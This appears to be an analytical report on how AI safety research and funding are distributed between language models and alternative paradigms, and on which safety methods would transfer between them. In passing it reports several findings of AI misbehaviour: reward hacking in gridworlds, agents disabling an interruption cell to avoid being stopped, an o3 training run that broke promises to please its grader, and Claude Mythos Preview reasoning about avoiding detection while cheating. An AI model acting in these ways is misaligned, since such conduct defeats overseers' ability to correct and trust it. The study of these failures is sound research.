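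Reinforcement learning safety is a borderline case. The review describes it as work on "reinforcement learning agents", and its listed papers include one on an agent that learns to plan in a puzzle game and another on training agents to ask for help before doing something irreversible. But at least three of the eleven items are about language models, and several others are general theory about rewards. Under the rule, it counts as work on an alternative because its main subject is agents trained by reward. Classifying it as neutral would cut the alternatives' share from 2.5% to 0.4%, or about nine people.

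Reverse engineering, which means working out what algorithms a network has learned, is harder to classify. It could in principle be applied to any neural network, and three of the 33 outputs listed in the review are about systems that play chess or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Most of the others are about language models or small transformers, so it counts as LLM-specific. If the method matters more than the system it is tested on, reverse engineering and ten similar agendas for studying the inside of networks could move to the neutral group. The LLM-specific share would then fall to 59%, and the share aimed at alternatives would not change.

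The LLM-specific share therefore depends heavily on the rule, while the alternatives' share stays tiny. Byrnes's "90%+" is slightly higher than the 86% in the table. The true figure may be nearer his, because the count uses the lowest possible number for three of the largest language-model agendas, for which the review gives open-ended estimates ("over 500", "100+"). The count also omits the review's later entries on testing, which cover topics such as deception and are mostly about language models. Some people, however, would not call the everyday training of commercial models safety research. Without it, the LLM-specific share is 82% and the alternatives' share is 3.2%.

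Added together, these headcounts greatly overstate the size of the field, because the same person can appear under several agendas. The 56 entries add up to about 2,170 people, over three times the 600 in the field growth analysis. The shares are safer to use than the totals, provided that researchers on alternatives are counted more than once about as often as everyone else.

The review probably also misses some work on alternatives. Arb says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things a researcher can already write a paper about, and the alternatives have fewer of those. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* left out Byrnes's agenda until he mentioned it in the comments. Missing even one person matters when an agenda has one to five people.

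Recent grants give a similar picture. The five largest AI safety grants that Coefficient and its recipients have described this year, all of at least $10 million, are:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on getting useful work safely out of models that might be misaligned
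- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress
- $50 million over two years for Kairos, which brings new people into the field
- $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that would draw top mathematicians into safety

None of the published descriptions mentions an alternative to large language models. But Resolution and the Tsimerman institute might do theory that applies to any kind of AI, and Resolution's grant alone is about 16% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. The share of safety money going to work that applies to any kind of AI could therefore be considerably larger in 2026 than the 11% of researchers who did such work in the 2025 count.

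### Two ways to measure the gap

About 35 safety researchers work on language models for every one who works on alternatives (1,875 / 53.5). The ratio is different for safety spending per dollar of capital. Few funders break their grants down by paradigm, so the spending figures assume that every researcher costs $250,000 a year. A different salary would change all the dollar amounts in proportion but not the comparison between paradigms. The headcounts are from 2025 and the capital figures are from 2026.

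| Paradigm | Researchers | Safety spending | Capital raised in 2026 | Safety spending per $1,000 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1,875 | $469m | $81.34bn (Anthropic's share offering only) | $5.76 |
| RL-first agents | 45 | $11.3m | $1.10bn | $10.23 |
| World models | 0 | $0 | $2.47bn | $0 |
| Brain-like AI and neuromorphic chips | 9 | $2.1m | None in the narrow total | – |
| All alternatives | 54 | $13.4m | $3.57bn | $3.75 |

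On this measure the alternatives get about two-thirds as much safety spending as language models, and RL-first agents get nearly twice as much. The comparison favors language models because it divides all safety spending on them by the money raised in a single company's share offering. Dividing instead by the $484 billion of private AI investment that went elsewhere in the first nine months of 2026 lowers the figure for language models to 97 cents per $1,000, about a quarter of the figure for alternatives. Much of that investment has nothing to do with building language models, so the fair figure is somewhere in between. Counting Prometheus as an alternative would cut the alternatives' figure to 86 cents.

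AI safety research neglects alternatives to large language models in absolute terms, with a few dozen people working on reinforcement learning and a handful on anything brain-like. It may not neglect them in proportion to the money behind them.

The two measures give different results because a safety problem doesn't get smaller when the company that might cause it is small. A paradigm with $10 million in funding and one safety researcher would get $25 of safety spending per $1,000, a higher ratio than any in the table, but all of its safety research would depend on one person. The ratio can also change suddenly when the amount of safety work stays the same. Ineffable's round in April took the closed funding for RL-first agents from zero to its present level, but didn't change the number of people studying how such agents go wrong.

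The ratio of safety funding to commercial investment helps show whether safety research is keeping up with commercial interest. The number of researchers working on a particular problem is a better indicator of whether anyone is likely to solve it, as long as they have the computing power they need.

World models received most of the narrow funding total, but none of the 56 safety agendas is mainly about how a system like V-JEPA 2 or Atlas could become dangerous. Two agendas, Guaranteed-Safe AI and Scientist AI, would instead use world models as part of a safer design. The count is zero partly because it covers whole agendas, and the interpretability entries may include individual papers on video models.

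### Why the work is concentrated

Anyone can download an open-weight language model and start experimenting the same day. Outsiders cannot study the undisclosed systems of Prometheus and Discovery Loop, and nobody can experiment on brain-like AGI. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says he expects this kind of AGI to come from the learning algorithm of the human cortex, and that nobody knows today how that algorithm works. But availability can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have been able to train small reinforcement learning agents for years.

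Research on language models also produces results faster. In 2025 researchers found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in general. The *Shallow review* lists 17 papers and posts on this "emergent misalignment" from that year. By contrast, Byrnes has worked full-time for years on aligning the kind of agent he expects, and says he still has no good plan. Students who need publications and grantmakers who need to show that a grant worked will find language-model projects more attractive, even if both problems matter equally.

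Safety researchers who study language models also have more employers to choose from, including AI companies and dozens of non-profits. The review lists "most of the industry" as the funder of everyday alignment work, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the funders of research on reading models' chains of thought. These companies sell language models and need people who can control how the models behave. For brain-like AGI safety, the review lists one funder, the Astera Institute. But according to Manifund, Astera's website describes the institute's main safety grantee as Simplex, a group that studies the geometry of what neural networks learn, often in transformers.

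Funders' main argument for focusing on language models is that they think the danger lies there. Unlike convenience, this is a reason to believe the work is in the right place. Coefficient Giving says that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. The evidence it cites all concerns language models, and includes fast progress, AI agents that write code, the leading companies' revenue and its own staff's use of AI.

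*My research agenda and work*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar case for a slightly different target. Its author expects the first AI capable of taking control to be a language model with added systems for continual learning and planning, and concludes that this type is the most crucial to align. The author concedes that Byrnes's brain-like AI could overtake it.

This argument is strongest if powerful AI comes soon, because a new paradigm would have little time to catch up. Coefficient has a team working specifically on the next few years, and says its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Hedging across timelines is different from hedging across paradigms, but a funder that takes a later date seriously has more reason to worry that the methods for building AI will have changed by then.

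### What the money of 2026 changes

Giving to AI safety should more than triple from 2025 to 2026. In August, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. By November, Manifund's grants database, Trace, had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in grants going back to 2007. *Announcing Trace* had put the total at $2.8 billion in August, and some of the increase reflects better record-keeping.

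Established organisations are now short of people more than money. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its growth, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A good group can also grow quickly. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus, which studies how abilities form inside networks during training, started with $143,000 in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million.

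Money is still scarce for small and unusual projects. Manifund and its partners set up a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a range that *We're building grantmaking.ai* says big funders can't serve. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but the money covered only 33 projects. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that accepts correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. BlueDot has filled part of this gap with over 1,200 small grants this year.

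Work on alternatives often starts with one person and an unfamiliar idea, so it could miss out on funding even as the total grows. Coefficient now makes its typical grant much faster and with only two people's approval, but applicants with unfamiliar ideas still have to persuade both.

Anthropic's share offering could increase funding far more, because employees and early investors now own shares they will be able to sell or give away. The money raised in the offering itself belongs to the company and is not available for charity. At the first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion, 1% of the shares would be worth $17.5 billion, over nine times what all the funders in the table expect to give this year. Nobody knows how much of this wealth will reach AI safety. Insiders usually have to wait months before selling, and the share price has already moved a lot. In September Coefficient Giving said it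 was preparing for a possible surge in donations but could not predict its size or timing.

None of that money is in the $1.85 billion. Even without it, doubling the 2025 research effort on alternatives would cost about $13 million a year on the same salary assumption, or 0.7% of this year's expected giving. Finding another 54 researchers who understand reinforcement learning, world models or the brain would be harder than paying them, especially since Ineffable and AMI Labs want to hire many of the same people. If the researchers came from existing safety teams, those teams would do less work on language models.

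## Which safety methods depend on language models

Separate safety funding for the alternatives matters less if existing methods already work on them, and some do. Researchers can test what a system does, or break its internal activity into simpler parts, whether or not it uses language. But they cannot read a system's reasoning if it doesn't write any down, and the tools that translate a network's activity into English currently work only on language models. The main training methods depend partly on language models.

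The four questions used to sort systems correspond to four features of current language models: they get their abilities from human text, they reason or answer in language, they are neural networks trained by gradient descent that researchers can partly read, and their weights are fixed. A safety method depends on one of these features if researchers would have to redesign or abandon the method for a system that lacks the feature.

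### Testing behaviour and reading reasoning

Researchers can run behavioural evaluations without looking inside a system. In the simplest kind, a questionnaire, they describe an imaginary scenario and ask the model how it would act. This only works on a system that can read the scenario, understand the human affairs in it and answer.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a language model's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide even to the behaviour of an agent built on that model. In one of their examples, the model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will retire its weights tomorrow, and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to find that news among emails, lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and it could do far more than answer yes or no. They call their evidence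 preliminary, but if giving a language model tools can make its answers a poor guide to its behaviour, replacing the language model altogether could too.

Researchers can instead give the system a real task and watch what it does. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 this way by having robot arms move objects. These tests don't require language, but the environment has to suit the system. For example, a mock office full of email can't be used to test a robot controller that can't read. Both kinds of test also need the system's weights to be fixed.

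To monitor written reasoning, a person or another language model reads the model's chain of thought and flags signs of deception. This requires language, and it works better if the model learned from human text, because its words are then more likely to have their ordinary meanings. The monitor doesn't see the network's internals, so it could keep working while the weights changed, as long as the model kept writing plainly.

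### Looking inside the network

A network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Any one number usually mixes parts of many concepts. Sparse decomposition tries to separate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, turned lists of 768 activations into 24,576 possible features. For an activation list x, feature i has the value

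fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original list by adding up one direction vᵢ for each active feature:

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Training chooses w, b and v to minimize the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty λ Σ fᵢ(x) on active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers name a feature by looking at what activates it, such as traffic lights. To test whether the network uses the feature, they can hold it at a high value and see how the network's behavior changes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) calls this test steering.

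None of these steps involves words. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to three world models for driving, and *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to an agent that plays a sorting game. In the driving models, a standard sparse autoencoder recovered about 68% of the variation in activations, but only 44% of the variation in how they changed from one observation to the next. This is a weakness because a world model is meant to predict change. It is also much easier to find a model's representation of a traffic light than its representation of a goal, because researchers can check for traffic lights using labelled pictures.

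The method needs activations that researchers can record and weights that stay fixed. If the system keeps learning, features found earlier may no longer describe it accurately.

Other tools translate activations into English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another language model's activations. The researcher copies activations from the model under study, inserts them into the oracle's input and types a question. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in a test or in real use. They put the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tended to pick whichever came last.

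*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without a question. The autoencoder compresses its input into a passage of English, then rebuilds the input from that passage. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the method showed that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that AI auditors with the tool did better than those without it on a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model.

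These translators depend on language models more than it first appears. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, so it starts out able to use that model's activations and produce text. A copy of a video predictor could use the predictor's activations but couldn't produce text. Using a language model instead would require training a converter to put the activations in a format the language model could use, and the converter would work well only if both networks represented the world in similar ways.

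*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text surrounding an activation and answer from that, without reading anything deeper. An oracle for a video model would have no surrounding text to reconstruct, so it couldn't use this shortcut and might seem less capable.

### Training a system to behave

Training on human preferences does not require a language model. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People can compare videos as easily as paragraphs, and researchers trained simulated robots this way in 2017, before chatbots made the method famous.

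Learning from human text first probably makes it easier for an AI to learn what people want. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a short forum note, argues that language models learn human values long before they are capable enough to take over, so developers can refer to a goal instead of having to define it. The note reports no experiments. If the argument is right, an agent without that background would have to infer what people want from human comparisons alone, and could get it wrong in more ways.

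Developers can also write the principles down and have a language model score outputs against them. A system that can't read could still learn from those scores. But it would receive the principles only as a reward, which is open to specification gaming like any other, and it could not consult them in situations that training had missed.

In one form of honesty training, a model completes a task, then reports what it did, including any cheating, and is rewarded for an accurate report. The system must be able to give such a report, and the developer must know the truth in enough cases to grade the reports. A language model could be added to an agent that can't produce language, but the reports might reflect what the language model had learned to say rather than what the agent had computed.

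Researchers choose the fault in deliberately misaligned test models, or "model organisms", so they know what an auditor should find. Some methods train the model on written documents, which only works for models that can process text. Others reward the bad behaviour directly or set up the training so that pursuing a wrong goal gets full reward. Researchers have done the latter with small game-playing agents by putting the prize in the same place every time, so an agent could get full reward by learning to go to that place instead of learning to seek the prize.

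### Methods against features

In the matrix, E marks entries supported by an experiment on something other than a language model, and A marks entries that rest on argument or on how the method works. The third feature has two parts, so "trainable" marks methods that only need to adjust the network and "readable" marks those that need to interpret its activations.

| Method | Ability from human text | Reasons or answers in language | Gradient-trained, readable network | Fixed weights |
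|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Yes (A) | Yes (A) | No (A) | Yes (A) |
| Tests on real tasks | No (E) | No (E) | No (A) | Yes (A) |
| Reading written reasoning | Helps (A) | Yes (A) | No (A) | No (A) |
| Sparse decomposition | No (E) | No (E) | Readable (A) | Yes (A) |
| Activation-to-English translation | Yes, as built (A) | Yes, as built (A) | Readable (A) | Yes (A) |
| Training on human preferences | Helps (A) | No (E) | Trainable (A) | Yes (A) |
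| Training on written principles | Yes (A) | Yes (A) | Trainable (A) | Yes (A) |
| Honesty training | Helps (A) | Yes (A) | Trainable (A) | Yes (A) |
| Misaligned test models | Some recipes (A) | No (E) | Trainable (A) | Yes (A) |

Only six of the 36 entries rest on experiments, and all six concern whether a method can work without human text or language. Every entry in the last column, on continual learning, rests on argument. Continual learning may not be the worst problem even though its column has the most entries marked "yes", because researchers could often deal with it by repeating a test or retraining a tool, whereas repetition doesn't help with a system that doesn't reason in words. Repeating this work would be expensive, though, and a system might change faster than researchers could keep up.

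### The case for transfer

A post on the Alignment Forum argues that, for the most part, research on aligning language models would still reduce the risk of catastrophe if the first AI capable of taking over were not a language model. It defines an LLM as an AI that developers first train on large amounts of data about the world, "including but not limited to language", and then fine-tune or train with reinforcement learning, using gradient descent throughout. It counts any other AI as a non-LLM AI. Examples include agents that learn to pursue goals before they know much about the world, hybrids that get much of their ability from symbolic programs, and groups of AIs that are far more capable together than any member is alone.

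This boundary differs slightly from the one set by the four features. With some fine-tuning, Atlas might count as an LLM in the post's sense, although its abilities come only partly from human text.

The post assumes that the non-LLM AI is at least as powerful as current language models but not wildly superhuman, and that people can train it to do specific things. The four training rows of the matrix depend on the AI being trainable. An AI this powerful can probably use language, even if it learned language late and does its thinking some other way. Questionnaires and honesty training might then work on it, but reading its reasoning would not.

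Direct transfer means reusing a method or finding on the new system. According to the post, behavioural evaluations, including automated auditors, should run on it unmodified. The post's reason for expecting sparse decomposition to work is that a general AI needs only a small part of its knowledge for any one task, so only a few components should be active at a time. Researchers could also repeat experiments first done on language models, such as training a model to have a hidden objective and asking a second team to find it. The matrix supports much of this. "Unmodified" is too strong for a system that can't hold a conversation, though the post's first assumption largely excludes such systems.

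Indirect transfer works even if no language-model safety method applies to the other AI, because developers would use well-aligned language models to help build, study or oversee it. For example, a trusted language model might monitor it for misbehaviour or help researchers design new safety methods.

The post describes what could go wrong. A non-LLM AI might generalise differently, so a personality test that reliably detects flattery in language models could predict nothing about the new AI's behaviour. A fault deliberately put into a test model might differ from faults that arise naturally. This is already a worry with language models, and a new paradigm could make it worse or better. The new system might also notice more quickly that it is being tested.

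Better-aligned language models might also be more useful to people building non-LLM AIs. The post describes this as the familiar concern that safety research can speed up capabilities. That seems right, but it still matters when a funder compares two grants, because if work on language models brings an alternative closer, it leaves less time to study that alternative directly.

The author was planning to work on language-model alignment and wanted to check that the work would keep its value. The post supports the claim that such research keeps some value under another paradigm, but it falls far short of showing that nobody needs to study the other paradigms. It also does not address whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

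### Do different networks learn similar representations?

The post's optimism rests partly on the hypothesis that different AIs learn similar internal representations because they learn about the same world. A stronger and better-known version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, holds that networks converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learned from. If that is true, it should be feasible to convert a video model's activations into a language model's.

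Researchers usually test the hypothesis by giving a set of pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then listing each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If three of the ten match, the item scores 0.3. This is a fair first test because a vision model trained only on images has not learned from human text.

The original study used 1,024 pairs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) got a score of 0.135 on that set in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared with the 0.01 expected by chance. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, or less than one match per hundred neighbours. It fell much less when both models handled the same kind of data. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other car, but in a huge one the vision model finds a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption naming the same make.

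The two models did agree on broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed steady as the collection grew. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 250 words, so missing description does not fully explain the gap.

Whether the similarity grows with capability depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. They shuffled the captions to estimate how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected each score for it. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours.

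*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that overall structure also converges if one compares which items are linked and ignores the distances between them. It links all the items in each model into a single tree, using the shortest possible connections, and counts the links that two models share. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 88% of those shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbour test. It also finds that the shuffling correction can itself remove a trend, and it treats convergence of overall structure as an open question.

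World models give a more direct test. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors for five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and pushing a block. Every predictor had the same six-layer transformer design, but each received its images through a different frozen vision network. Over ten rounds of training, the internal representations of the predictors with transformer-based vision networks generally became more alike, but those of the predictor with a ResNet, an older non-transformer design, did not become more like the others.

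The ResNet version's representations differed from those of the transformer versions even in the maze, where it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer versions (72–74%). Its poor planning on most tasks therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference. Two world models can evidently do a task about equally well while representing it differently.

Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, training only a small adapter between them. In the maze, the hybrids succeeded 72–90% of the time. On a harder task involving a wall, they succeeded 0–64% of the time, and the two worst hybrids both took their first layers from the same weak planner. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the converter that an English translator would need. The adapter worked best between two competent models on an easy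 task, and neither was a language model.

Results from an agent trained to act look more encouraging. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained an agent to imitate 10,000 demonstrations of following instructions such as "go to the red ball" in a grid world. The agent saw no other text. Milano and Nolfi compared its representations of the instructions with those of several language models and got scores of 0.70 to 0.73 on a measure based on the 15 closest matches, nearly as high as the language models scored against one another.

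There were only 108 instructions, built from six verb phrases, six colours and three objects, so guessing would score about 0.14 and roughly grouping similar instructions would score much higher. The agent also took language as input, and the comparison covered how it represented its instructions, not its plans. The agent learned by copying a scripted demonstrator, so the result is weak evidence about agents that learn from reward.

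Changing the architecture seems to matter less when the training text stays the same. Wang and colleagues matched sparse features between a transformer and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The average correlation between best matches was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two transformers that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for single digits or punctuation marks.

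Architecture can also make models similar without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on the measure of overall structure that Gröger and colleagues had corrected. A high score between two transformers is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same things about the world.

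Agreement on broad categories might be enough for a translator to show that a video model is representing a car, or a person stepping into the road. Safety researchers usually need finer distinctions, such as the one between an agent that is trying to finish its task and one that is trying to look as if it has finished. None of these experiments tested whether two networks represent such distinctions in the same way.

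## What survived the last change of paradigm

AI safety researchers have already been through one change of paradigm. In 2016 the most impressive AI systems learned by playing games, and many safety researchers expected advanced AI to be some kind of reinforcement learning agent. By 2023 much of the field was studying chatbots. The older work is therefore a rough test of how useful safety research remains after the field moves on to a different kind of system.

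In five well-known cases, the research question nearly always survived the change of paradigm, the method usually needed rebuilding, and the specific results often stopped applying. Sometimes only the researchers carry over, taking their experience to a new problem.

### Human preferences, from backflips to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward. They therefore trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards it predicts for two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

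P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

so a clip that leads by one point should win about 73% of the time.

Training on the predicted rewards nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated-robot tasks, using 700 comparisons per task. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the real score by a similar algorithm, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

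Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the same method on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They first fine-tuned it on answers that people had written, then had contractors rank its outputs to provide the comparisons. In 85% of cases, people preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. Fine-tuning the large model took less than 2% of the computing originally used to train GPT-3.

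The question, the method and the main finding all carried over, and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both papers. A narrower lesson from 2017, that comparisons should be collected throughout training, held up less well. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, agents behaved strangely, and one learned to keep the ball in play at Pong without trying to score. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and still got good results, probably because their model could already write well and needed only a modest adjustment.

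The method is still in use. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists it among the usual training stages for leading AI systems, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check.

### Circuits, from photographs to text

Circuit analysis began on networks that classify photographs. In *Zoom in*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that the connections between features form understandable algorithms called circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

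Their group studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle, and *Curve Detectors* reports that these neurons fire at only 10% of positions in an image. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, then built a new network by hand that follows the same steps. The handmade neurons responded much like the originals across a range of curve sizes and angles.

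Chris Olah had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic by December 2021, when he and his new colleagues extended the project to language models. A forum post, *Transformer Circuits*, quotes their explanation: "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try." Distill was the online journal that had published the project's work on images.

Transformers move information between tokens by an operation called attention, which InceptionV1 does not have, so researchers could not simply repeat their earlier analysis. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed new mathematics that separates the part of an attention unit that determines which tokens to copy from and the part that determines what information to copy.

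The same people kept working on the same question, but they had to rebuild the method, and the curve detectors were of no use for text. Most work on circuits in 2026 concerns language models, although researchers have returned to vision by applying a related tool, the sparse autoencoder, to world models for driving.

### Gridworlds, rewritten as text

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of gridworlds, which are small simulated environments laid out like a chessboard, to test eight safety problems. Each had a reward that the agent could see and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In the boat race, for example, the agent was supposed to sail laps of a track. It earned 3 points whenever it entered an arrow tile in the right direction and lost 1 point per step. Stepping on and off the same tile for 100 steps earned 50 × 3 − 100 = 50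 points, as much as sailing laps.

The researchers trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In four of the environments, both agents earned high rewards but low hidden scores. In the boat race they moved back and forth, and in another environment they put a bucket over their heads so that every tomato plant looked watered.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the same grids to language models as text, without explaining the objective. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two cells, even though its written reasoning mentioned the oscillation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed the laps as intended. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between that reward and the hidden score widened.

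The old scores do not always mean the same thing for the new systems. One grid has a shortcut that carries a 30-point penalty, but only when a supervisor is present. The 2017 agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. The language models took it either way, so their low hidden scores came from ignoring supervision rather than exploiting its absence. In a test of whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect. It walked onto the tile, could not move, and wrote that the item "must have been picked up."

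Researchers are still adapting the grids. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them and adds office versions of the same problems, including a database migration. The question still applies and the method works once adapted, but researchers have to check why a model got its score before comparing the model with the old agents.

### The coin at the end of the level

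Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

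They then made the end wall permeable to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. But its value function gave its highest estimates beside the wall, so the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin.

Varying the training by placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

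Researchers have since found close equivalents in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to choose answers by their position instead of their content.

A harder version of the problem arises when a model learns to seek high scores from its grader, the program that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite CoinRun as a precedent. They fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late version broke a promise in order to finish a task 87%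 of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

The CoinRun remedy may not work here. Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well however varied the tasks are, so training can't penalise its reason for behaving well. The question carried over, and so did the basic test of separating two goals that had always coincided, but the most encouraging result may not have. Lee Sharkey, who thought of the CoinRun demonstration, later co-founded Apollo Research, which ran the o3 study with OpenAI.

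Detailed results can fail to carry over even between similar agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, matching the colour instead of the shape. Brown and Young trained 108 maze-running agents to find coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

### MIRI's theory of idealised agents

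The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began working on AI safety years before deep learning became the dominant approach to AI. Its early technical work was mathematics about idealised agents, so it includes no experiment to compare with the others. Much of this work concerned how a perfectly rational agent should make decisions or reason about mathematical claims it has not had time to check.

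MIRI's work on shutdown has had more influence on experiments. An agent that expects a positive reward if it keeps running, and zero if someone switches it off, does better by preventing the shutdown. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues examined several ways of changing an agent's goal so that it would neither resist shutdown nor seek it, but none met all their requirements.

Leike and colleagues turned the problem into a gridworld. The direct route to the goal crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends, and a button elsewhere disables the cell. The direct route earns 42 points if nothing happens and −100 if the agent freezes, so on average it earns

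0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

Going to the button first takes four more steps but earns 38 points every time. A2C learned to press it.

MIRI also contributed to the idea behind the CoinRun experiment. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the idea to 2016 posts by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and by Christiano. A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, partly a MIRI project, described deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but pursues other goals once in use. Højmark and colleagues treat deceptive alignment as the extreme case of the behaviour they measured.

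Researchers therefore still study several of MIRI's questions, and the Corrigibility Research Fund now gives grants for work on one of them. MIRI's methods mostly did not carry over. Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2015 shutdown paper as an example of how abstract alignment research had been, and developers do not use MIRI's proofs to train chatbots. In 2024 MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of research.

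### A rough transfer record

| Line of research | Question | Method | Main result | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circuits | Yes | Partly, rebuilt for transformers | No | Yes |
| Gridworlds | Yes | Partly, rewritten as text | Partly | Some |
| CoinRun | Yes | Partly, with new ways to separate goals | Partly | Some |
| MIRI's theory | Partly | No | No | Some |

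If "partly" counts as half, 90% of the questions survived, 50% of the methods and 40% of the results. These figures are judgements about five cases and don't measure how much of the money spent kept its value. Preference learning has probably affected more AI systems than the other four combined, so a funder who backed only that line would have done very well. Funding only proofs about idealised agents would have had little effect on today's training methods.

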